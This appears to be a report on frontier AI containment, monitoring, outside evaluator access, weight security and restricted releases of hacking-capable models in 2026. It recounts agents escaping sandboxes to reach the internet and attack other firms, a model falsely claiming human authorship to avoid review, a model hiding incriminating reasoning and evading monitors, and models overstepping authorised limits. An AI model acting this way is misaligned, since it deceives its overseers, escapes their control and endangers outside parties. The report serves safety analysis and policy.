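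The security work dealt with several weaknesses that the July agents had used. OpenAI removed shared services that agents might exploit, reduced the number of permanent permissions, and strengthened the isolation around any program that runs model-written code. It designed the new network controls so that breaking into one program or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. It applied the strictest rules to Astra and to all cyber work. In mid-August, many Astra tasks were still on hold because they did not yet meet those rules.

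OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every word or word fragment it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions over the whole run. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

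If the system reports a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the run. In June, by contrast, staff looked into an alert and let the test continue. OpenAI says it has also made clearer who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

The process may still be too slow for some attacks. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting the activity. With the time allowed for checking, up to an hour could pass before anyone stops the agent. That would have been quick enough in July, but Mythos 5's malicious package reached 15 machines in about an hour. OpenAI says it eventually wants the most serious alerts to shut a run down automatically.

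The company also changed its training to reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If this works, it will remove some of the pressure that led agents to attack Hugging Face, but the test environment still has to contain the model if the training fails.

### The escape of 20 September

On 20 September, about a month after the August announcement, another agent escaped. The model, which was in training, exploited a mistake in the network settings to gain limited internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that it used this access to reach another company's chatbot.

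OpenAI said in a statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), that the model had found a way out of the offline environment the company had built to replace live internet access. The harm seems to have been slight compared with July, but the incident showed that deciding to keep models offline was not enough to contain them.

OpenAI paused both training and testing of its most capable models. On 28 September, during the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case like those already used in aviation and nuclear power, which argues in detail and with evidence that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls safety cases for AI an aspiration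 and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in other industries will be hard.

On 1 October, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on its most advanced models and went back to running them internally, at most 11 days after it had paused. AISI had restarted most of its testing that week with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

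### An offline copy of the web

OpenAI's models now train without live internet access. They still have browsers, coding tools and programs for operating a computer, but they browse a large collection of saved and indexed web pages. An agent can practise searching and using applications without affecting a real website, and it can communicate only with agents that OpenAI has authorised it to contact.

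In this environment, a sandbox restricts what the model can do, a virtual machine (a simulated computer) separates its work from the physical computer, and network controls cut the whole cluster off from the internet. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* reports that OpenAI requires these limits to hold even if an agent makes sustained and sophisticated attempts to get past them. The failure of the package service in July had shown why this is necessary.

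OpenAI tested the new barriers by having teams of agents, running on its best hacking models, look for ways through them. The agents found weaknesses, including some that allowed limited internet access. OpenAI says it has since installed patches, tightened its network and informed the suppliers concerned. It has set aside a lot of computing power to continue this testing and will use the results when deciding whether training and tests can go ahead.

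Using models to attack the barriers makes sense because they can try more routes than a human team could, and because the barriers have to withstand models of about the same ability. In July, AISI described a similar but smaller exercise, in which its engineers used leading models to look for mistakes in the settings of its own research platform.

As in tests of dangerous capabilities, a failed attempt to escape proves little about whether the barriers are secure. The attacking agents may have had too little time or poor instructions, and they may not have tried as hard as a model would if escape were its own goal. The next model may also be better at escaping than the ones that tested the barriers. OpenAI therefore needs to repeat the test with each new model. The new model should first attempt the task in an environment whose security doesn't depend on the barriers being tested.

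As of 18 November, OpenAI was still training its models without live internet access. It plans to continue until its safeguards are good enough to justify wider access, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI hasn't described what would count as good enough. OpenAI also says only that "most" evaluation can be done without the internet. The tests that do need it require particular care, especially if they measure a model with its safeguards off.

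### Why a quiet autumn proves little

Most of the evidence that the new environments are safer comes from OpenAI. The company has been open about many of its failures, which makes its account more believable, but its main claim is only that its agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. There may still be difficult routes, or easy ones that a monitor would notice. In the second case, safety would depend on how quickly staff responded.

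The time since the last escape is also weak evidence of improvement so far. Counting only the escapes on 26 May, 8 July and 20 September, OpenAI's agents got onto the internet about once every 58 days. If escapes happened at random at that rate and nothing had improved, the chance of no escape in the 48 days from 1 October to 18 November would be e^(−48/58), or about 44%. That chance would fall to 5% only after nearly six months without an escape. The calculation is rough because it uses only three escapes, and the models and the amount of testing keep changing. An escape may also have gone unnoticed, as happened for months with the models tested at Irregular.

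The outside checks that OpenAI has named don't show whether the rebuilt environment is secure. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its account of the July incident, and METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour. On 23 July, AISI published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors of leading AI companies. That work independently tested one kind of safeguard, but it came before OpenAI's August changes. Within OpenAI, a safety advisory group may review the decision that a model's protections are sufficient, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight. These bodies can stop a bad decision, but outsiders still have to rely on the company's own account of the result.

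There was also no settled standard for an inspector to apply. On 12 October, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the practices AISI thinks AI developers most urgently need and how it will work with industry and others to develop them. The Australian guidance a month later gave testers a practical starting point. The public would learn much more than it could from a list of controls if a developer invited an outside team to attack its environment and published the number of attempts, the time allowed and the general result. The developer could do this without revealing any specific weakness.

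### The price of staying offline

OpenAI says its August changes caused great expense and delay, even before it built stronger barriers in the autumn. A complete air gap would cost more. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that physically separating the data centres from the internet would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world, and he doubted the extra security would be worth it. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer complained in September that outsiders underestimate how hard it is to isolate these models, but still thought it could be done.

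An offline environment is also less realistic. Saved pages go out of date, and no real person replies to a message or reacts to a mistake. A model may learn habits that fail on the live web, or work out that it is in a test. OpenAI sells agents that browse websites for users, so its models will eventually have to deal with the real internet. Training them offline postpones that until they have had more safety training and OpenAI has added other safeguards. Testers have much less reason to connect a helpful-only model, or one they have fine-tuned to be dangerous, because nobody intends to release it to the public and so it never has to learn to behave well on the live web.

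## Giving outside evaluators unguarded models while keeping the weights secure

If a developer keeps a dangerous model offline and lets no one else test it, the public has to rely on the company's own account of how dangerous the model could become. But to check the worst case, outsiders need access that ordinary customers never get, such as a helpful-only version, permission to fine-tune the model, or internal information about how the company trained and tested it. Each of these increases the number of people who could leak something.

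*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in practice, outside evaluators often have limited access, little technical information and days rather than weeks for testing. For example, AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Three levels of access

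Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about it and time, then combine them into three access levels (AL1 to AL3). The table shows what evaluators can do with the model at each level. The last column lists the safeguards the paper suggests for that kind of access, though it doesn't prescribe a fixed set for each level.

| Level | What evaluators can do | Mistakes this helps them avoid | Security measures |
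|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Question a helpful-only version, read its reasoning, switch classifiers off | Mistaking a refusal for a lack of ability | Evaluators see only text |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also fine-tune the model on their own data and see the probabilities behind its answers | Missing rare answers, or abilities that prompts don't bring out | A restricted interface, secure hardware, nondisclosure agreements, separation of duties |
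| AL3 (white-box) | Also inspect and alter the model's internal activity, and choose their own training objective | Missing hidden behaviour, including deliberate underperformance | An interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, or work on the developer's premises |

Evaluators also get more information at each level. At AL1, they learn which hazardous subjects the training data covered and which safeguards the company uses. At AL3, they can read the company's full internal test reports. The paper sets a minimum of 20 business days for AL1 and AL2, and more for AL3.

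The model's output probabilities matter because a dangerous answer may be rare. If a model gives one once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who collects 1,000 answers still has a 37% chance of never seeing it, since 0.999^1,000 is about 0.37. An evaluator who knows which short answer to look for can use the probabilities to calculate how likely the model was to give it. This works less well for a model that reasons at length first, because its answer depends on reasoning that can vary between attempts.

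Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompts miss, as it did with the small Llama model's suppressed biology knowledge. With more time and information, evaluators can also avoid overstating the danger, because they can repeat tests that give surprising results and find out which tools the released product will have.

One kind of access can partly make up for a shortage of another. Evaluators who can see the probabilities, for instance, need fewer samples and so less time. But Charnock and colleagues don't think the kinds are interchangeable. Some hidden behaviours are very hard to find from a model's answers alone, even for someone who has seen all its training data.

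They argue that companies could offer AL2 now without significant security risk. This seems a little optimistic, because they also warn that evaluators might use the probabilities to work out parts of a model's design, and that an evaluator's fine-tuning data would help attackers if it leaked. They recommend ordinary safeguards from other industries: expiring accounts, logs of who opened which file, background checks, and supervised rooms for reading documents.

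Those safeguards mainly limit what an evaluator could steal, misuse or accidentally leak. They don't contain an agent, because it acts through the machines the evaluator connects it to, even if the weights never leave the developer's servers. Irregular's faulty environment let models attack outsiders without anyone stealing weights.

### What the European code asks for

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it classes as having "systemic risk". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet those duties, and its safety and security chapter covers both testing models and protecting their weights.

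Measure 3.2 of the Code requires state-of-the-art tests. Under Appendix 3.2, developers must bring out a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could, using methods that may include fine-tuning. OpenAI followed much the same principle with gpt-oss when it considered what a well-funded attacker could do. The result depends on which attackers the developer considers, and under the Code the developer draws up the misuse scenarios itself.

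Appendix 3.4 says that testers should have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists". It gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most tests. Appendix 3.5 extends these terms to independent outside evaluators. Developers must involve such evaluators before release unless the model is similar to one already found safe, or the developers have searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any.

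The words "if it exists" apparently mean that a developer that has never made a helpful-only version doesn't have to make one for evaluators. In practice it may have to anyway, because it must match what attackers could do, and removing refusals is one of the first things an attacker would try.

Measure 3.5 requires outside testing to continue after release. Developers must give selected evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days.

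Measure 6.1 requires each developer to name the attackers its security is meant to stop. These must include insiders and outside groups without state backing. The Code describes such a group as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Insiders include AI models that try to copy their own weights and staff who cause accidental leaks.

Appendix 4.2 requires encryption and a register of every device that holds unreleased weights. Appendix 4.3 limits how many people can access the weights and suggests limiting how fast data can leave. Appendix 4.4 requires background checks on anyone who might gain access to the weights, and Appendix 3.5 applies this rule to evaluators' access.

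Commitment 6 exempts a model from these protections if it is less capable than some open-weight model. The Code applies this test to individual versions of a model, so a version fine-tuned to be dangerous would seem to need protection if it is more capable than any open-weight model, even after the developer has published the base model. The protection lasts until the developer publishes that version's weights or securely deletes them.

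Measure 7.3 requires developers to report all this to the EU's AI Office, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. They must also compare the model's risk when its safeguards are on with its risk when its abilities are fully drawn out, and describe the access and resources they gave evaluators. This would let the regulator spot a weak test that the public doesn't know about.

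The Code is voluntary. Developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, and following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls were due to start on 2 August 2026. About two months later, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported that no law anywhere required outside evaluations. The Commission may therefore be able to inspect a model itself, but a developer that hasn't signed the Code has no clear duty to invite anyone else.

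Charnock and colleagues equate AL1 with the Code's standard of "best practice", AL2 with "the state of the art" and AL3 with "more innovative" methods, though they acknowledge that others may read the Code differently. Few evaluators get the 20 business days they set as a minimum.

### How secure the weights need to be

The Code refers developers to *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND interviewed about 30 experts, identified 38 ways to attack an AI company and judged which attackers could use each one.

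| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, standard cloud security |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that makes the weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
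| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

The Code's minimum list of attackers corresponds roughly to SL3. A developer has to plan for state hackers only if it expects them. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5, and the 2026 *SL5 Standard for AI Security* offers a first set of requirements.

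It is hard to say how close developers are to securing their weights. In *Security*, a talk on data centres published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker relies on her own estimate because developers' security levels are "not publicly stated anywhere". So an evaluator or a government can't easily tell whether a company protects its most dangerous models from states, criminals or only opportunists.

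SL2 doesn't protect against insiders, and evaluators who work on a company's internal systems count as insiders. A company at SL2 that admits evaluators relies on their honesty and the security of their laptops. SL3 deals with this by letting authorised people use the weights only through software that makes the weights hard to copy.

Limiting how fast data can leave also helps. Suppose an attacker finds a way to smuggle weights out through the channel that carries a model's answers. At 400 characters a second, much faster than anyone reads, one terabyte of weights would take about 80 years to leave. But a large test might run 1,000 sessions at once, which would cut that to about a month. RAND's experts disagreed sharply over whether such limits work and whether they would interfere with legitimate use.

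Such limits don't stop a dangerous answer from leaking, because it may fit on a single page. Internal information is even harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that someone can reveal a technical insight in a brief conversation or by leaving it on a screen. A company worried about theft might therefore do better to let evaluators fine-tune a model on its servers than to show them how it trained the model.

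### Ways to test a model without holding a copy

Evaluators usually work remotely, sending questions or tasks to a model on the developer's servers and getting its answers back. OpenAI and Anthropic have also worked more closely with AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. They gave both bodies several versions of their safeguards to attack, explained how the safeguards were designed and where they were known to be weak, and later described the work publicly.

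With remote fine-tuning, the evaluator uploads training examples, the developer trains the model on its own computers without releasing the weights, and the evaluator queries the resulting model. According to Charnock and colleagues, companies have offered this before. Remote fine-tuning is especially useful for testing models that customers can fine-tune, since the evaluator can try what a malicious customer might do. The developer has to switch off any filter that would reject harmful examples, or the test will measure the filter instead of the model. It also has to protect or delete the retrained model.

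Evaluators also have secrets to protect. If they upload hazardous questions, the company may keep them or even train on them, which would spoil the test. The Code forbids developers to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of pre-release outside tests without permission, but a contract can't make it technically impossible for them to do so.

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that can work on data without revealing it to the machine's owner. In principle, it could keep the weights from the evaluator and the evaluator's questions from the developer. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw this approach, known more broadly as confidential computing, as the next step in protecting weights, but it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues still thought such tools needed to become more efficient for large computations. They also knew of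 no case in which outside evaluators had tried full white-box access on a closed model.

Questions about nuclear weapons may be classified, so a government may prefer to run the model on its own secure systems. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has worked with Anthropic in this way. Officials can then ask about real secrets, whereas a company without clearance has to use harmless stand-ins. But outsiders can't examine the questions or answers, so the public has to trust the agency as well as the company.

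### The dispute over British access

Remote access also lets a developer, or the government that regulates it, withdraw a model from an evaluator at any time. In September 2026, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had not received Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had said the model was available only to a set of American organisations. Kelly (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic twice declined within a month to submit a model for British testing.

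On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said this had been the policy for every new leading model.

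That doesn't quite fit with what de Zoete told the committee, since AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The Americans may have finished reviewing Astra first, or the policy may have been newer or looser than the official suggested.

The stated reason was that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, giving defenders a short head start makes sense. But the same software runs in Britain, and a British tester might find a danger that the American review missed. AISI's accident in July would have been another reason for caution, though the official quoted by Politico didn't mention it.

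In October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was "very confident" that this access would continue, according to The Indian Express, but he warned that a country relying on someone else's technology can't assume any arrangement is permanent. His announcement didn't settle the dispute, because he didn't name all the models, and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google.

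AISI's access rests on voluntary agreements, so Britain had no legal right to demand it. European regulators have a stronger legal position because their powers come from a law that applies to companies selling in the European market. A company could still avoid European testing of a model by not offering it there.

### Four days to test GPT-6 Astra

Evaluators who do get access often lack the time to use it well. SecureBio agreed to test Astra's biology abilities in five business days and narrowed its plans to fit, but then got only four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, says that at least 20 business days are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

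After such a short test, failing to find danger is even weaker evidence of safety than usual, because evaluators have no time to build new tests or find out why an old one failed. Longer tests may delay a release and take up staff time, so a company racing its competitors has a reason to keep them short.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, blames the companies' bargaining power and wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how thorough they must be. An evaluator that refuses bad terms may lose its access, so it is hard for evaluators to raise standards on their own. A shared standard such as AEF-1 at least lets them show how far a company fell short.

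In mid-September, Anthropic tried a different arrangement, in which evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture work inside the company with employee-like access. They can see far more than a remote tester, and the weights don't have to leave Anthropic. But another part of Anthropic already has a business relationship with Accenture to promote its AI tools, and the European Code requires outside evaluators to have no financial dependence on the developer. Whether Accenture would meet that requirement depends on how much the business is worth to it. Neither company addressed the possible conflict in its announcement.

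Independence is difficult even for non-profits. METR acknowledges that getting free computing from AI companies and working with their unreleased models encourages friendly relations with them. NPR reports that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, and many people with the right skills have worked at the companies or know people who work there. Government testers depend less on the companies, but as the British case shows, they may depend on another government.

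Companies have good reason to keep weights, hazardous answers and methods of defeating safeguards secret, because a leak could directly help an attacker. They have a much weaker case for withholding test conditions, such as which version evaluators received, whether they could fine-tune it, how long they had, who paid, and whether the company could edit the findings. SecureBio's disclosure that it had four days helped readers judge how much confidence to place in the result, without giving attackers anything useful. In METR's review of gpt-oss, OpenAI also kept its danger thresholds secret. If its concern is that developers would train models to score just below a published threshold, that is a reason to share the threshold in confidence with a regulator or evaluator, so that someone outside the company can check that it was applied.

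## Restricted release of Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra

Like outside evaluators, some customers get models with fewer safeguards. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI sold such versions to customers they had vetted, mostly security teams, while the public got more restricted ones.

### One set of weights, two products

In June 2026, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies in a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards.

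Fable's extra safeguards are classifiers that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to build competing AI models or to train them on Fable's answers. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Software that connects to Fable directly gets a refusal unless its developer has arranged a fallback. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the classifiers flagged requests in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they flagged most questions about biology and chemistry.

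Anthropic can switch these filters off one subject at a time. Glasswing partners get the model without the cyber filters. Anthropic planned to lift the biology and chemistry filters for selected biologists and leave the cyber filters on.

The filters seem hard to bypass. Outsiders competing for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on almost any request. However, AISI made progress towards one in a brief test.

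But anyone who stole Fable's weights would have Mythos. Anthropic conceded that a determined, highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting the model's biology abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, but it did not think such states were prioritizing this.

### What Mythos 5 can do without safeguards

For most of its biology and chemistry trials with people, Anthropic used an early helpful-only version of Mythos 5. It compared the results with two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons.

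Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1. It judges the model to fall short of CB-2, but says this is much less clear than for earlier models. It also thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The strongest sign of CB-2 ability came from a harmless exercise in crop protection. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all the specialist teams. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

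If expertise made no difference, generalists would take the top two places about one time in five, so the result fits Anthropic's suggestion that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But with only six teams, the specialists may still have had an advantage and been unlucky. No team worked without the model, so the time saved is only an estimate.

In a chemistry trial, seven chemists used the model and a comparison group of three used only the internet. Anthropic reports that the model helped significantly. In a separate trial, five teams planned a biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps.

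Reviewers also found that the model rarely produced new ideas and sometimes continued with a plan after identifying its flaws. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether any of the biological designs would work. The evidence supports restricting the model, but it doesn't show how much closer the model would bring an attacker to a working weapon.

### Astra's 27 days from warning to release

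While still developing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI found that it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It announced this on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

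OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules. It prioritized safety and alignment research as it moved this work into more secure environments. OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August but still held back some smaller experiments.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified Astra as Critical, making it the company's first model to reach that level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the answers had been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In another assessment, it broke out of a hardened browser's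 sandbox and ran commands on the computer.

OpenAI released Astra two days later, on 3 September, in a version meant to refuse advanced cyber requests. Unlike Anthropic with Fable, OpenAI relied heavily on refusal training as well as filters. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can keep trying after a refusal, so OpenAI also used classifiers and monitors that can stop a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

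At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cyber work. OpenAI planned to extend this access to Daybreak Blue, the broader of two access levels in its programme for security professionals. The narrower level, Daybreak Red, offers models that OpenAI has fine-tuned for hacking.

### Models fine-tuned for hacking

OpenAI's August tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how little relaxing the filters can achieve by itself. The company gave its models advanced requests, such as developing a chain of attacks or bypassing a login, and counted how often they complied. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives these results:

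| Version | What OpenAI changed | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | Nothing | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Removed the filters around the model | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Fine-tuned an older model for cyber work | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Fine-tuned GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse less and improve some hacking skills | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied because OpenAI had changed the weights. The test measured whether the models complied, not how skilled they were.

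Whether fine-tuning also adds skill depends on what the developer trains for. The first GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI previewed in May, was mainly meant to refuse fewer requests, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). A later version showed some added skill. OpenAI reports that it scored 85.6% on the hacking benchmark CyberGym, compared with 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5.

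GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol at ExploitGym, the test that the agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face, and at finding new flaws in current open-source software and judging how serious they were. It did worse on another test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributes this to the model sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports. It also did worse on ExploitBench under the standard limit of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. OpenAI rated both models High but not Critical. These results are some evidence that specialised training would not make GPT-5.6 Sol much more dangerous, but OpenAI was developing a product, and someone seeking the worst case might train it differently.

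GPT-6 Cyber, a fine-tuned version of Astra, followed on 5 November. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that it did better than Astra on most cyber tasks, including those Astra did not refuse, so the training had improved its skill as well as reduced its refusals. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, and OpenAI rates it Critical.

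OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox. Reports of its work on the Linux kernel differ. Help Net Security describes working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, while The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) also cites a TechCrunch report of patches for 948 "potential" issues. The second description is a much weaker claim about the model's ability to attack, because a potential issue may turn out to be harmless.

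OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within its task. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, it left a forbidden target alone in 99.93% of tests without safety instructions and in all tests with them. At a 0.07% failure rate, about 14 of 20,000 agents without safety instructions would attack the target, so even this model needs isolation.

Anthropic's programme for biologists relaxes filters rather than using a separately fine-tuned model. This avoids creating a second set of dangerous weights and lets the company withdraw access without retraining.

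### How customers are vetted and watched

OpenAI checks the identity of Daybreak users and limits what they may use the models for. Users must also attest that their work is authorised. Since 1 September, individual members have needed a physical security key to log in, which makes it harder for someone to use a stolen password. OpenAI monitors customers' use of the models. It also advises customers to run security work in an isolated environment and specify which systems the model may access.

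Anthropic keeps all conversations with Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days to look for misuse spread across several requests. It says that it does not train on this data and that it logs each time an employee views it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page for a later version, describes a planned alternative in which automated checks run on data stored on the customer's own systems. Security teams and life scientists apply through separate verification programmes.

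These checks establish who holds an account, but they can't guarantee that a vetted company will keep everyone else out. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos* mentions an investigation into reported unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, through an outside supplier. Anthropic announced an expansion of Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, which helps more defenders but also gives attackers more staff, suppliers and weak passwords to exploit.

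A developer that runs the model on its own servers can at least cut off access. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their June launch. After the US government lifted export controls, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations with the government's approval. But the suspension also cut off defenders who had come to rely on Mythos.

### Employees use the model first

A developer's own staff and automated agents usually work with a new model before any customer does, and they may give it access to source code and internal servers. Internal use is therefore a form of deployment that needs monitoring, even if nobody outside the company knows the model exists. In one example from Anthropic's June system card, Mythos 5 tried to claim that a human had written its code so that it could avoid a second review.

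OpenAI previously paused internal use of a model designed for long tasks because of such concerns, then restored access with added monitoring. OpenAI deliberately left its safeguards for long-running models off during the July test.

Critics say that internal use too often lacks such protection. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said models inside AI companies had not necessarily been through much safety testing and companies had not deployed internal safeguards. He also suggested that published evaluations might not represent how companies use their models.

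The criticism fits the July incidents, but in those tests the developers had removed safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The incidents don't show that employees routinely work with unguarded models. Chan suggested that missing cyber safeguards might have contributed to some recent incidents, but he didn't name a specific case.

OpenAI had also tightened its rules by the time he spoke. Since August, it had required monitoring whenever Astra used tools inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that a model like Astra must pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. These rules are sensible, but outsiders can't easily check whether the company follows them.

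Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI found that Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When told to evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that it had asked for this behaviour, and that Astra broke fewer safety rules overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's simulation of the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

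AISI later found that Astra attempted more supply-chain attacks than earlier OpenAI models, which suggests that this improvement did not extend to every situation. A single honeypot (a test with a tempting forbidden target) is weak evidence of how a model will behave when the temptation is different.

On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The decision suggests that alignment tests can stop a release, even one with obvious commercial value. But a model that oversteps its limits may do more damage inside the company, where it could have access to sensitive systems, than in a customer's chat window. Shelving the release prevents the public from using the model directly, but OpenAI would have to restrict internal use separately.

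### What restriction costs defenders

Security professionals object to these restrictions because they often need to do the same things as attackers, such as writing an exploit to check whether a repair works. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. According to The Vanguard USA, some researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

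Hugging Face met this problem in July, when leading American models with their cyber filters on declined to help it respond to the break-in. The agents attacking the company were running without their usual cyber filters. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, according to Fortune. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argued afterwards that every defender needs broad access to AI.

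OpenAI has responded by giving more help to defenders it can identify. It added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme after the break-in, and its *Daybreak* page advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. Both companies describe their strictest settings as temporary. Anthropic has already loosened some of its own. IntuitionLabs reports that an August update cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%.

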